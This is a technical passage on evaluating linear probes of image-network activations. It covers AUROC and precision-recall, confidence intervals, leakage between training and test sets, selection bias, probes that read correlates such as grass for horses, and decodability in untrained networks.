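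McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the choice between the two measures should not depend on how rare the positives are. They prove that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas the precision-recall area rises more if the pair is near the top. Suppose two probes each rank ten images, two of them striped. The first probe puts the striped images in places 1 and 8, and the second in places 4 and 5. Both have an AUROC of 0.63, but their average precisions are 0.63 and 0.33. The first probe is better for someone who will look at only the top three images, since the second puts no striped image there, but the second is better for someone who must find both striped images, because they need to look at five images instead of eight.

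McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when the classifier's use is still undecided, or when missing a positive is very harmful. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are very harmful and only the highest-ranked examples matter. They warn that in data with several groups, the precision-recall area tends to favour improvements in the group where positives are more common. In one of their simulations, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other, and selecting for precision-recall area lowered the AUROC in the group with fewer positives.

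The case for using AUROC to compare probes on one network is stronger than the case for using the precision-recall area. *Resolving power* (2023) points out that the precision-recall area is also an imprecise estimate when there are few positives. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that AUROC alone is a poor guide to how a probe will perform on a rare feature, but reporting the precision at the intended threshold and the real prevalence solves that problem.

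### Standard errors and paired comparisons

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, AUROC is an average over 2,500 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each image appears in 50 of them. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUROC of A takes this into account:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outrank a random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ by A/(2 − A) and Q₂ by 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The standard error is then 0.032, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.84 to 0.96. Treating the positive–negative pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.006, which is far too small.

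When positives are scarce, adding negatives reduces the standard error of AUROC only slightly. At an AUROC of 0.90, ten positives and ten negatives give a standard error of 0.074, and increasing the negatives to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.065. The standard error formula also needs a correction for tied scores, according to *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018). Ties are common when an ensemble's members vote.

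Suppose a single probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and a bootstrap ensemble has 0.91. A researcher who tests them on separate sets of images would need about 6,200 positives and 6,200 negatives in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, according to Hanley and McNeil's method for planning sample sizes.

Testing both classifiers on the same images gives a much more precise comparison, because many of the same images will be difficult for both. If SE is the standard error of each AUROC and r is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)). With 50 positives and 50 negatives, this is 0.045 for r = 0, 0.010 for r = 0.95 and 0.005 for r = 0.99. A gap of 0.01 on 100 test images is therefore convincing only if the errors in the two AUROCs are almost perfectly correlated.

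Hanley and McNeil described a paired test for Gaussian scores in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). The usual choice today is the DeLong test, from *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (1988), which makes no assumption about the distribution of scores. For each positive, the test takes the share of negatives that the positive outranks under one probe and subtracts the same share under the other probe. It does the corresponding calculation for each negative, then computes the standard error from the spread of these differences. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) applied DeLong tests to pretrained networks that detect pneumonia in children and found that most of the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance.

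A DeLong test treats both classifiers as fixed. It can show that one ensemble ranks images better than one probe, but training both on a different sample of images might reverse the result. To find out whether bootstrapping helps in general, a researcher would have to repeat the comparison on several training samples.

All these formulas assume independent test images. The gorilla study's test photographs came from only 21 animals, so its AUROC for sex is much less certain than it would be if each photograph showed a different animal. Resampling animals instead of photographs gives a more realistic interval.

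### Related images in training and test sets

Near-copies of training images in the test set can raise a probe's score even if the probe is no better at recognising the feature. A probe with many dimensions and few training images usually separates those images perfectly. When it does, it will also classify an exact copy of any of them correctly, even if the labels are random.

A simple bound shows how much this can matter. Suppose a share c of the test positives, and the same share of the test negatives, are copies of training images, and the probe ranks every pair that includes a copy correctly. If its AUROC on the other images is A, the AUROC on the full test set is

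1 − (1 − c)²(1 − A)

With 5.8% copies and an A of 0.90, the AUROC is 0.911. The increase of 0.011 is too small to make a bad probe look good, but it is as large as the difference in AUROC between many pairs of probes.

The 5.8% comes from *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026), where 94 of the 1,612 test images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Removing them and rescoring the same classifiers lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates for 3.3% of test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, two older, widely used collections of small photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used a different criterion and counted about 8% in CIFAR-10. Most classifiers were right on 99% to 100% of these, which inflated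 their overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

The effect is often larger when many photographs show the same individual. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) trained the same network on two different splits of the photographs. Accuracy was 91.9% when all of a tree's photographs were kept on the same side of the split and 99.2% when photographs were assigned at random. For a collection of retinal scans, *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) calculated that a random split of the images would put about three quarters of the test patients in the training set too.

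Sometimes the effect is hard to detect. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compared random splits of satellite images with splits by scene, and AUROC was higher with random splits for 20 of 30 random seeds. A fair coin lands heads at least 20 times in 30 tosses about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) removed 460 brain scans from a test set because they also appeared in training, and accuracy didn't fall. The duplicated scans may have been harder than average, so the stable score doesn't prove that the original split was sound.

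Leakage can also change which method looks best. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Deep Embeddings for Tree Species Classification* (2025), a small neural network trained from scratch did best when pixels from the same plot of forest could appear in both the training and test sets. When the split kept each plot within one set, that network ranked almost last, and embeddings from pretrained networks did best. Leakage could similarly distort a comparison between a linear probe and a more flexible one.

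Splitting by animal, patient or scene prevents this leakage, but web images may have no obvious groups. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) grouped photographs by uploader, source page, burst of shots and visual similarity. Checking for visual similarity also helps when groups are known, because copies can occur in different groups. *bioLeak* (2026) found 21,435 pairs of near-duplicate samples in a gene-expression workflow that held out whole studies.

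Software can make grouped splits look more stable than they are. StratifiedGroupKFold, a function in the scikit-learn library, keeps groups together and balances the classes. *When local gains fail to transfer* (2026) ran it with 21 random seeds on data from one wildfire and got only three different splits. The variation across those seeds is therefore weak evidence of how much the score depends on the split.

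### Choosing the best layer

People often fit a probe to every layer and report the best test score, which tends to overstate the true AUROC. Suppose probes on 12 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.032. If their estimation errors were independent, the highest of the 12 scores would average 0.95. But the probes are scored on the same test images, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of layers, the highest score would average about 0.92. That increase is still larger than the improvement an ensemble is likely to provide. Choosing the penalty or the pooling method on the test set inflates the score further.

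Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the final score:

1. Divide the groups into folds and set one fold aside for testing.
2. Use cross-validation on the other folds to choose the layer, the pooling method and the penalty.
3. Refit the chosen probe on all of those folds and score it on the test fold.
4. Repeat with each fold as the test fold.

Different folds may favour different layers, so the result estimates the performance of the whole selection procedure, not of any one probe. With enough images, it is simpler to make every choice on a validation set and use the test set once.

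### Out-of-bag scores

An image's out-of-bag score averages only the members that did not train on it, about 37 out of 100. The AUROC of these scores estimates how well the ensemble will rank new images, but this doesn't work well with very few members. With three members, a quarter of the images are in every resample and so have no out-of-bag score, compared with about 1% with ten members.

Duplicate images make out-of-bag scores unreliable. If an image has one copy in the dataset, a member that missed the original still has a 63% chance of having trained on the copy. With ten photographs of each animal, nearly every member trains on at least one photograph of every animal, so out-of-bag scores have the same flaw as a random split unless the researcher resamples whole animals.

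### A bias that lowers AUROC

With very few images, researchers often use leave-one-out cross-validation. They train a probe on all the images but one, score the remaining image, and repeat for every image. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) found that this can make AUROC too low. Leaving out a positive slightly reduces the share of positives in the training set, and leaving out a negative slightly increases it. A strongly regularised probe gives most images a score close to that share, so positives tend to score slightly lower than negatives. On random data, where the correct AUROC is 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

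The same bias makes weak regularisation look better than it is, which can lead to a poor choice of penalty. Austin and colleagues correct it by also removing one random training example of the opposite class each time, which keeps the class balance constant. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Out-of-bag scores can have a similar bias, which a researcher can avoid by resampling positives and negatives separately.

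Another solution is to leave out one positive and one negative at a time and check whether the probe scores the positive higher. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) recommends this approach for small datasets, because pooling scores from different folds can bias AUROC and averaging the AUROCs of small folds is noisy. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, it requires 2,500 fits, which is feasible for a linear probe.

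### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test shows whether a score is better than chance for a particular dataset and procedure. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure and records the AUROC, usually hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the run with the original labels.

*Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 shuffles to test probes on 37 photographs of emeralds, which a gemologist had sorted into three clarity grades. The paper compared four vision transformers of the same size, using leave-one-out scores and averaging the AUROCs for each grade against the other two.

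| Training of the network | Logistic regression | p-value | SVM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| Images with captions (SigLIP 2) | 0.74 | 0.011 | 0.70 | 0.018 |
| Reconstruction of hidden patches (MAE) | 0.64 | 0.053 | 0.55 | 0.209 |
| Unlabelled images (DINOv3) | 0.63 | 0.079 | 0.53 | 0.277 |

When Hackett and colleagues replaced the activations with random numbers, logistic regression scored 0.47 and the SVM 0.43. The leave-one-out bias would produce scores slightly below 0.5, though with so few images, chance could also explain them. The shuffled runs have the same bias, so the p-values already account for it.

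The table contains eight tests, so a simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by eight, giving about 0.006. Only the two results for the network trained on labelled photographs have p-values below that. Each test compares one network with chance, so the p-values are not evidence that this network is better than SigLIP 2.

For a permutation test to be valid, a researcher who picked the best layer for the real labels must also pick the best layer for each shuffled run. If the images come in groups, the shuffle must also keep each group together. To test a probe for sex in gorillas, for example, the researcher should assign a random sex to each animal. Shuffling the labels of individual photographs would give different labels to pictures of the same gorilla, and a probe that merely recognised individuals could then appear significant. Even a valid test can't rule out that the probe detects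 something correlated with the property of interest instead of the property itself.

### Predicting AUROC on a different kind of data

A probe that does well on one collection of images may do badly on another. The ordinary cosine similarity between its direction and that of a probe trained on the new collection is a poor guide to how well it will transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicts AUROC on new data much better. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, then tested this finding more widely and explained why the measure works.

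For two probe directions u and v, the measure is

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the new data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Suppose the first number in an activation has a standard deviation of 1, the second has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.32, which suggests very different probes. But the second number hardly varies, so both probes rank the examples almost identically, and their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is above 0.99.

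Ying and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on 24 text datasets and compared each probe with one trained on the data it had to transfer to. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis similarity between the two probes explained 94% to 99% of the variation in AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% to 72%. They tested only language models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B).

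Their explanation assumes balanced classes and Gaussian scores. As in the stripes example, AUROC is then Φ(s/√2), where s is the gap between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class. When the best probe separates the new data almost perfectly, the Mahalanobis similarity to that probe is about s/√(4 + s²). Both curves flatten as s grows, so AUROC plotted against similarity is nearly a straight line. Similarities of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to AUROCs of 0.5, 0.61, 0.79 and 0.97.

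The reference probe needs labelled examples from the new data, and those same examples can be used to measure AUROC directly. The method is therefore more useful for explaining why two probes with similar directions transfer differently. The reference should be a logistic-regression probe or similar, since the line explained only 79% of the variation when Ying and colleagues used mean-difference probes.

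On images, the line relating similarity to AUROC would differ between features of different difficulty. A probe identical to the reference has a similarity of 1, whatever the reference's AUROC is. A similarity of 1 would therefore correspond to an AUROC of about 0.9 on the CelebA faces, which is roughly what logistic regression averaged there, but to nearly 1 for an easy feature such as a watermark.

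## When the probe reads a correlate of the feature

Suppose someone trains a "horse" probe on photographs in which most horses stand on grass and few of the other images show grass. The loss falls whenever the horse images' scores rise relative to the other images' scores. Numbers in the activation that respond to horses and numbers that respond to grass can both produce this rise, so the probe usually puts weight on both.

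As in the Waterbirds example, held-out images from the same collection don't show that a horse probe is responding to grass, because most of the horses in them stand on grass too. But if the test compares only horses off grass with grassy images that have no horse, a probe that responds only to grass has an AUROC of 0.

### Why a correlate gets weight even when the feature is enough

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a maximum-margin probe for horses will also use grass, even when the horse alone separates the classes perfectly, if grass correctly separates the images nearest the boundary. Their proof starts from a probe that uses only the feature and makes no errors. Its margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest images. Adding a small weight on the correlate moves those images farther from the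 boundary. The other images are already far enough away that the small change doesn't make them limit the margin, so the margin widens. Their experiments used text, but the proof is geometric and applies to any activations that meet its conditions.

Suppose a probe reads two numbers for each image. The first is +1 if the image has a horse and −1 if not, and the second does the same for grass. In the training images, all the horses are on grass, at (1, 1), and all the other images are at (−1, −1). The direction (1, 0), which uses only the horse number, puts both classes 1 away from the boundary. The direction (1, 1) puts them 1.41 away, so an SVM learns that direction. It gives a horse on a beach, at (1, −1), a score of exactly zero.

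Adding one beach photograph to the positives changes the SVM's direction to (1, 0), because any weight on grass now narrows the margin. The mean difference hardly changes; with 49 horses on grass and one on a beach, it is (2, 1.96).

The SVM is less reliable on real activations. With 2,048 numbers per image and 100 images, the probe can also classify the beach photograph correctly by using a chance pattern that distinguishes that one image, while keeping most of its weight on grass.

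### Which of two confounded features wins

Let h be the average change that a horse makes to an activation, and g the change that grass makes. If the two always occur together in the training images, the mean-difference probe is w = h + g. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a typical horse on a beach is at (h − g)/2, and its score is

(h + g)·(h − g)/2 = (‖h‖² − ‖g‖²)/2

The probe detects this horse only if horses change the activation more than grass does. Fisher's linear discriminant compares hᵀV⁻¹h with gᵀV⁻¹g instead of comparing the squared lengths of h and g, where V is the covariance matrix within each class. A feature therefore counts for more if it changes activation values that otherwise vary little.

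When two features are confounded, the probe therefore reads the stronger one. Experiments in 2026 found this pattern for 37 features of text, such as whether a passage was in Spanish or contained code, in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Which feature a probe read depended mostly on which one moved the average activation more. Naming the intended feature in the prompt barely changed the result. The experiments did not include images, where a feature's strength will depend on other things, such as how much of the picture it fills. Grass often covers far more of a photograph than the horse does, which gives it an advantage after average pooling.

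### Probes trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can do without seeing the feature at all. They used unpooled activations from near the end of a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, including buildings, dogs and cars. For each object, they followed these steps:

1. Fit an ordinary probe, by logistic regression without a penalty, to 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
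2. Run this probe on more images without the object until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as positive.
3. Fit a second probe with these 50 false positives as its positives and the original 50 negatives as its negatives.
4. Test both probes on 100 images with the object and 100 without it.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the probes trained on false positives 74%. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the "sink" and "toilet" probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from correlates.

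They also generated synthetic images that matched each direction as closely as possible. The images for the ordinary "car" probe appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road. When they subtracted the component this probe shared with its false-positive counterpart, the vegetation and road became much less prominent.

### Do the false positives contain lookalikes?

A false positive for "horse" may show a cow, which has similar legs and a similar coat, or a distant horse that an annotator missed. A probe trained on such images could learn something about horses without using the background. Among the false positives that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues display, those for "dog" seem to share features of living animals, while those for "building" contain sky and those for "car" contain roads and buildings. A probe that mistakes cows for horses has a different fault from one that responds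 to grass, but the paper's definition of a spurious correlation covers both because it includes anything that predicts the object without being necessary for it.

The way the experiment selects images strengthens this objection. Suppose that the first probe had found exactly the right direction for horses, with no weight on grass, and that scores in both classes were Gaussian with the same spread. An accuracy of 81% would put the class means 1.76 standard deviations apart. The negatives that crossed the threshold would average 1.43 standard deviations from the mean of all negatives, toward the horses. Given enough of them, a second probe would find the same direction and also reach about 81%, because the first probe had picked out images that resembled horses.

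Much of the similarity of 0.62 may also have come from the negatives, because both probes in each pair use the same 50. Two mean-difference probes that share their negatives have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even when their positives are unrelated random images. Logistic regression stays fairly close to the mean difference when there are so few images and so many dimensions, so the shared negatives may have a similar effect here.

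The experiment shows that a direction can classify an object fairly well even if nobody trained it on that object, but it can't tell us how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from backgrounds. Tests that locate the probe's evidence in the image, or change the background, are better for measuring this.

### Localisation maps

A linear probe on an unpooled grid has a separate weight for every channel at every position. Its score is therefore a sum of contributions from the positions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues spread the constant b evenly over the H × W grid, which gives position (i, j) the contribution

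b/(HW) + ∑ w꜀ᵢⱼa꜀ᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the channels c. The contributions add up exactly to the score, so a map of them shows which parts of the image raised it. The maps for "car" often highlighted wheels and the road beneath the car.

The "building" probe often responded to an upper corner of the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the corner helps to tell whether a photograph was taken outdoors, possibly because it often contains sky. That doesn't explain why the probe responded to one corner instead of the whole sky. For this, they suggest that the padding a CNN adds around the edges of an image lets it encode absolute position. Probes on pooled activations were much less prone to this. Other visualisations of the probe did not easily reveal this reliance on the corner, and neither would a test score.

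### Changing the background

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the object. They call accuracy on the edited images hard accuracy. A second measure, the segmentation score, is the share of a map's positive contributions that falls on the object.

They compared ordinary probes with probes trained on segmentation masks, which outline the object in each training image. A mask-trained probe learns to predict, at each position, whether the object is there. A mixed probe averages the mask-trained direction with the logistic-regression direction. These are the results with 50 training images per class:

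| Probe | Pooled | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Mean difference | No | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Mean difference | Yes | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Mask-trained | No | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Mask-trained | Yes | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Mixed | No | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
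| Mixed | Yes | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Changing the background reduced logistic regression's accuracy from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Pooling slightly raised both ordinary and hard accuracy, although it removed 98% of the weights. Masks gave the best hard accuracy but greatly lowered ordinary accuracy. The mixed probes avoided most of that loss.

Some of the drop in accuracy may have causes other than lost correlates. Cut-out objects on unrelated backgrounds are unusual images and may produce unusual activations. If the new backgrounds shifted all the scores up or down together, accuracy at the old threshold would fall, but AUROC would not, because it depends only on the ranking. The segmentation scores allow comparisons between probes but are hard to judge alone, because even a map spread evenly over the image would score the fraction of the area that the object covers.

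More training images helped the logistic regression probe but not the mean-difference probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 positive images share a correlate, the one image without it barely changes the mean.

### What bootstrapping does to a shared correlate

If all 50 horses in a training set stand on grass, so do all the horses in every resample. The members of a bootstrap ensemble then agree closely, but this only means that another 50 horses on grass would give a similar probe, not that the probe detects horses rather than grass.

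Now suppose that two of the 50 horses are on a beach. A resample of 50 positives misses both with probability (48/50)⁵⁰, or about 13%, so in an ensemble of 100 probes, about 13 never train on a horse without grass.

| Horses without grass, out of 50 | Share of members that train on none of them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% |

The effect on the ensemble depends on the penalty. In the two-number example, a member with almost no penalty has a direction close to (1, 0) if its resample includes a beach photograph and (1, 1) if it doesn't. If 87% of members have the first direction and 13% have the second, their average is about 5 degrees from (1, 0). A single probe fitted to all the images would point along (1, 0), so the ensemble is slightly worse here.

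With a strong penalty, every member's direction is close to the mean difference of its resample, which is (2, 2) for a member with no beach photographs and (2, 1.84) for one with four copies. All the members rely on grass almost as much as on horses, and they hardly disagree.

Similar failures occur in other kinds of ensemble. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict how a block would move when a simulated robot pushed it, using activations from a frozen vision transformer. When they made the floor slippery, the prediction error rose to 2.8 times its usual level, but disagreement among the networks fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks had not learned to use the block's response to earlier pushes, so a change in that response did not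 cause their predictions to diverge.

Even separately trained models can share many of their errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 visual question-answering models amount to fewer than three independent voters. Members of a bootstrap ensemble probably share even more of their errors.

### When members split between two cues

Averaging members that rely on different cues gives a probe that relies on both. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) measures the effect on accuracy in whole networks trained on images whose tint was a misleading clue to the class. Two networks that relied on colour scored 17.6% and 13.5% on test images, and their ensemble scored 16.6%. Combining the first with a network trained on outlines raised accuracy to 44.3%, still well below the 57.3% that the outline network scored alone.

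Mixing cues can still be a sensible hedge when nobody knows which one is right. *Objective-Driven Ensembles* (2018) analyses a regression with two predictors that are nearly identical in the training data but independent in the test data. Only one affects the outcome, with coefficient β. A model that must pick one has an extra squared error of 0 if it picks correctly and 2β² if it doesn't, or β² on average. Relying equally on both gives β²/2 whichever one is correct. However, a single probe with an L2 penalty already splits its weight between two near-identical predictors, so it gets this benefit without an ensemble.

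The ensemble members' disagreement may be more useful than their average. If some members rely on horses and others on grass, they will disagree about a horse on a beach and about an empty meadow. A researcher can score a large set of unlabelled images and label those with the most disagreement. Out-of-bag scores, which come only from members that did not train on the image, also help. If these scores are low for horses on beaches, the background is a likely cause.

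A single probe doesn't give this warning, because it produces one score per image and usually classifies all its training images correctly. Cross-validation would also reveal labelled horses with low held-out scores, so an ensemble isn't strictly necessary. Either way, someone has to look at the images, because ensemble members also disagree about blurred or unusual photographs.

Ensemble members are less likely to disagree, and so reveal the problem, when the probe relies more heavily on the correlate. If every training horse is on grass, the score for a horse on a beach depends on the difference in strength between the horse and grass features. When the strengths are nearly equal, small differences between resamples can change the score's sign, and the members' votes split. When grass is much stronger, the members agree on the wrong answer, that there is no horse.

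### Training images that separate the feature from the correlate

The best evidence for a remedy comes from work on the last layers of networks, which are linear classifiers on the final activations. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) refitted the last layer on images the network had not trained on, varying the size of the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones. Refitting substantially improved accuracy on the worst group only when the new images were better balanced than the original training set.

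Hill and colleagues' results did not support their initial suspicion that the improvement came from logistic regression's tendency towards the widest margin. On Waterbirds, the correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was below 0.3. The choice of images probably matters more for avoiding a correlate than the choice between logistic regression and an SVM.

Balancing can be combined with averaging. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged the weights of ten logistic regressions to get their Waterbirds result. Each regression was trained on all the images from the smallest group and the same number drawn at random from each of the other groups. A bootstrap ensemble can do something similar by resampling separately within each combination of feature and correlate, so that every member's sample includes beach horses. But if there are only two photographs of beach horses, every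 member still depends on those two.

Balanced images help only if the feature is decodable. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) also treats decodable features as common in networks that rely on a misleading cue.

Hard negatives, which have the correlate but not the feature, are often easier to find than positives without the correlate. For example, photographs of empty meadows are much more common than photographs of horses on beaches. If all the positives and half the negatives have grass, the grass part of the mean difference is half what it would be with no grass among the negatives. If all the negatives have grass too, that part disappears. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend searching for hard negatives but did not test this. The probe's own false positives, correctly labelled, can be used as hard negatives. The negatives still need variety, because a probe trained only on horses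 and cows in meadows may learn to detect anything that isn't a cow.

Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples mattered for medical features of skin lesions. Probes trained against random lesion images were 50% to 65% accurate, while probes trained against images that experts had marked as lacking the feature were 60% to 75% accurate. Probes for rulers and dark borders, which have no medical meaning, reached 80% to 90%. If a ruler often appears beside a particular kind of lesion, a probe for that lesion may well rely on the ruler because it is easier to detect.

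Edited images can supply combinations of feature and correlate that are missing from a collection. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to ResNet-50 activations for nine broad kinds of object. When trained on ordinary photographs, it correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background but only 86% on random backgrounds. Adding training images with random backgrounds improved both figures, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. But editing can introduce a new correlate. If only the positives have cut-out edges, the probe may learn to detect the edges, so both classes need the same editing.

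Matched pairs, which differ only in the feature, do the most to separate the feature from its correlates. Zaigrajew and colleagues used such pairs, each consisting of a watermarked photograph and a clean copy.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) used generated images to make ensemble members differ. When two cues always coincided in training, ordinary ensembles of networks relied only on the easy one, such as colour. Rewarding the members for disagreeing on generated images that combined the cues in new ways shifted them towards other cues. Bootstrapping does not reward disagreement, and its resamples contain no new combinations of cues.

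### Separating directions after training

Another approach is to fit several probes together and penalise similarity between their directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) did this for mean-difference directions on CelebA, where features such as "beard" and "necktie" often occur together. The penalty made the directions almost perpendicular with little change in average AUROC, although a very strong penalty reduced AUROC sharply.

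They also trained a network on faces with two artificial marks, a timestamp and a white box. The box appeared in 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Deleting the ordinary timestamp direction reduced accuracy on clean images. Deleting the separated direction reduced it much less and made the network more resistant to added timestamps.

This method needs labels for the correlate as well as the feature, and it assumes that the true directions are perpendicular. That may be wrong for features such as "beard" and "moustache", which could share part of their representation. The method also needs some images that contain one without the other. When Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images where red shapes were always triangles and triangles were always red, the directions for "red" and "triangle" were nearly as similar as those from two repeated probes for the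 same feature.

### Finding and testing for a correlate

A probe's weights can sometimes reveal a correlate that no labelled image would expose. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. They set each class's initial weight vector to the CLIP vector for its name, trained it on images, and then searched for unrelated phrases whose vectors the trained weight vector had come to resemble. One such phrase for "fire truck" was "firemen".

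To check this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. A version of CLIP trained on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in all the pictures without firemen. It recognised the peafowl in only 5% of the pictures with firemen and classified 93% of them as fire trucks. The method needs a network that also represents text, and it can find only correlates on its list of phrases.

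The most direct test for a suspected correlate is to calculate AUROC only on images that contain either the feature or the correlate but not both, such as horses off grass and grass without horses. A probe that reads only horses should do about as well on these images as on ordinary ones, and one that reads mostly grass should fall below 0.5. The test doesn't need many images, since an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 20 of each kind.

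## When the feature is readable but the network does not use it

A network can carry information about a feature through all its layers without using it. Each layer computes new activations from the previous ones, and these usually still vary with the feature, because the layer's weights would have to cancel its effect quite precisely to remove it. ResNets and vision transformers preserve even more, since most of their blocks add to the activations instead of replacing them. Training also does little to remove a feature that doesn't affect the network's answers, because removing it wouldn't make them more accurate.

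The final activation can hold a lot of information that the output layer doesn't use. Suppose a network sorts images into two classes and its final activation has 2,048 numbers. The network picks the class with the larger weighted sum of those numbers. The difference between the two sums is also a weighted sum, so the answer can change only when the activation moves along one particular direction. Movement in the 2,047 dimensions perpendicular to that direction has no effect, yet a probe whose direction lies within them could have an AUROC of 1. Even with 1,000 classes, at least 1,049 dimensions would have no effect on which class the network picks.

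### What an untrained network already contains

Some features are decodable before a network has learned anything. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They fitted logistic-regression probes to the upper layers of two CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with random weights. The probes decoded all three features above chance. Colour was the easiest and texture the hardest, and probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the colour perfectly. In another set of images, small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger letter. Probes on the same layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

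Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify images by one of three features while the other two varied independently. The trained feature became easier to decode, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other two became harder to decode than in the untrained network but stayed above chance, so training removed some, but not all, of the information the task didn't need.

A feature can become less decodable during training even if it would help predict the label. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, while shape was less decodable in some layers than before training. In a smaller experiment without images, networks relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on a difficult one that matched it 90%. The difficult feature was reliably decodable only when the network used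 it, so decodability and use sometimes go together.

These results suggest fitting the same probe to the same architecture with random weights as a control. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) did this for a vision transformer trained to classify images, using a probe that predicted whether each image patch contained the edge of an object. About 34% of the test patches did, so random scores would give an average precision of about 0.34. The probe reached 0.60 on the untrained network and 0.83 on the trained one, so about half of its improvement over chance did not require training the network.

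Another probe estimated how far away each patch of an indoor scene was. The probe's average error was 0.88 metres at the trained network's best layer and 1.12 metres at the same layer of the untrained network. Sanghavi suspects that the probe on the untrained network did better than a constant guess because the network's tokens encode position, and the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something close to the camera.

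A baseline probe on raw pixels measures how well a linear classifier does without any network, while one on an untrained network also includes the effects of the architecture, such as pooling and position information. If a probe on the trained network scores no higher than either baseline, its score is not evidence that the network learned the feature.

### Control tasks

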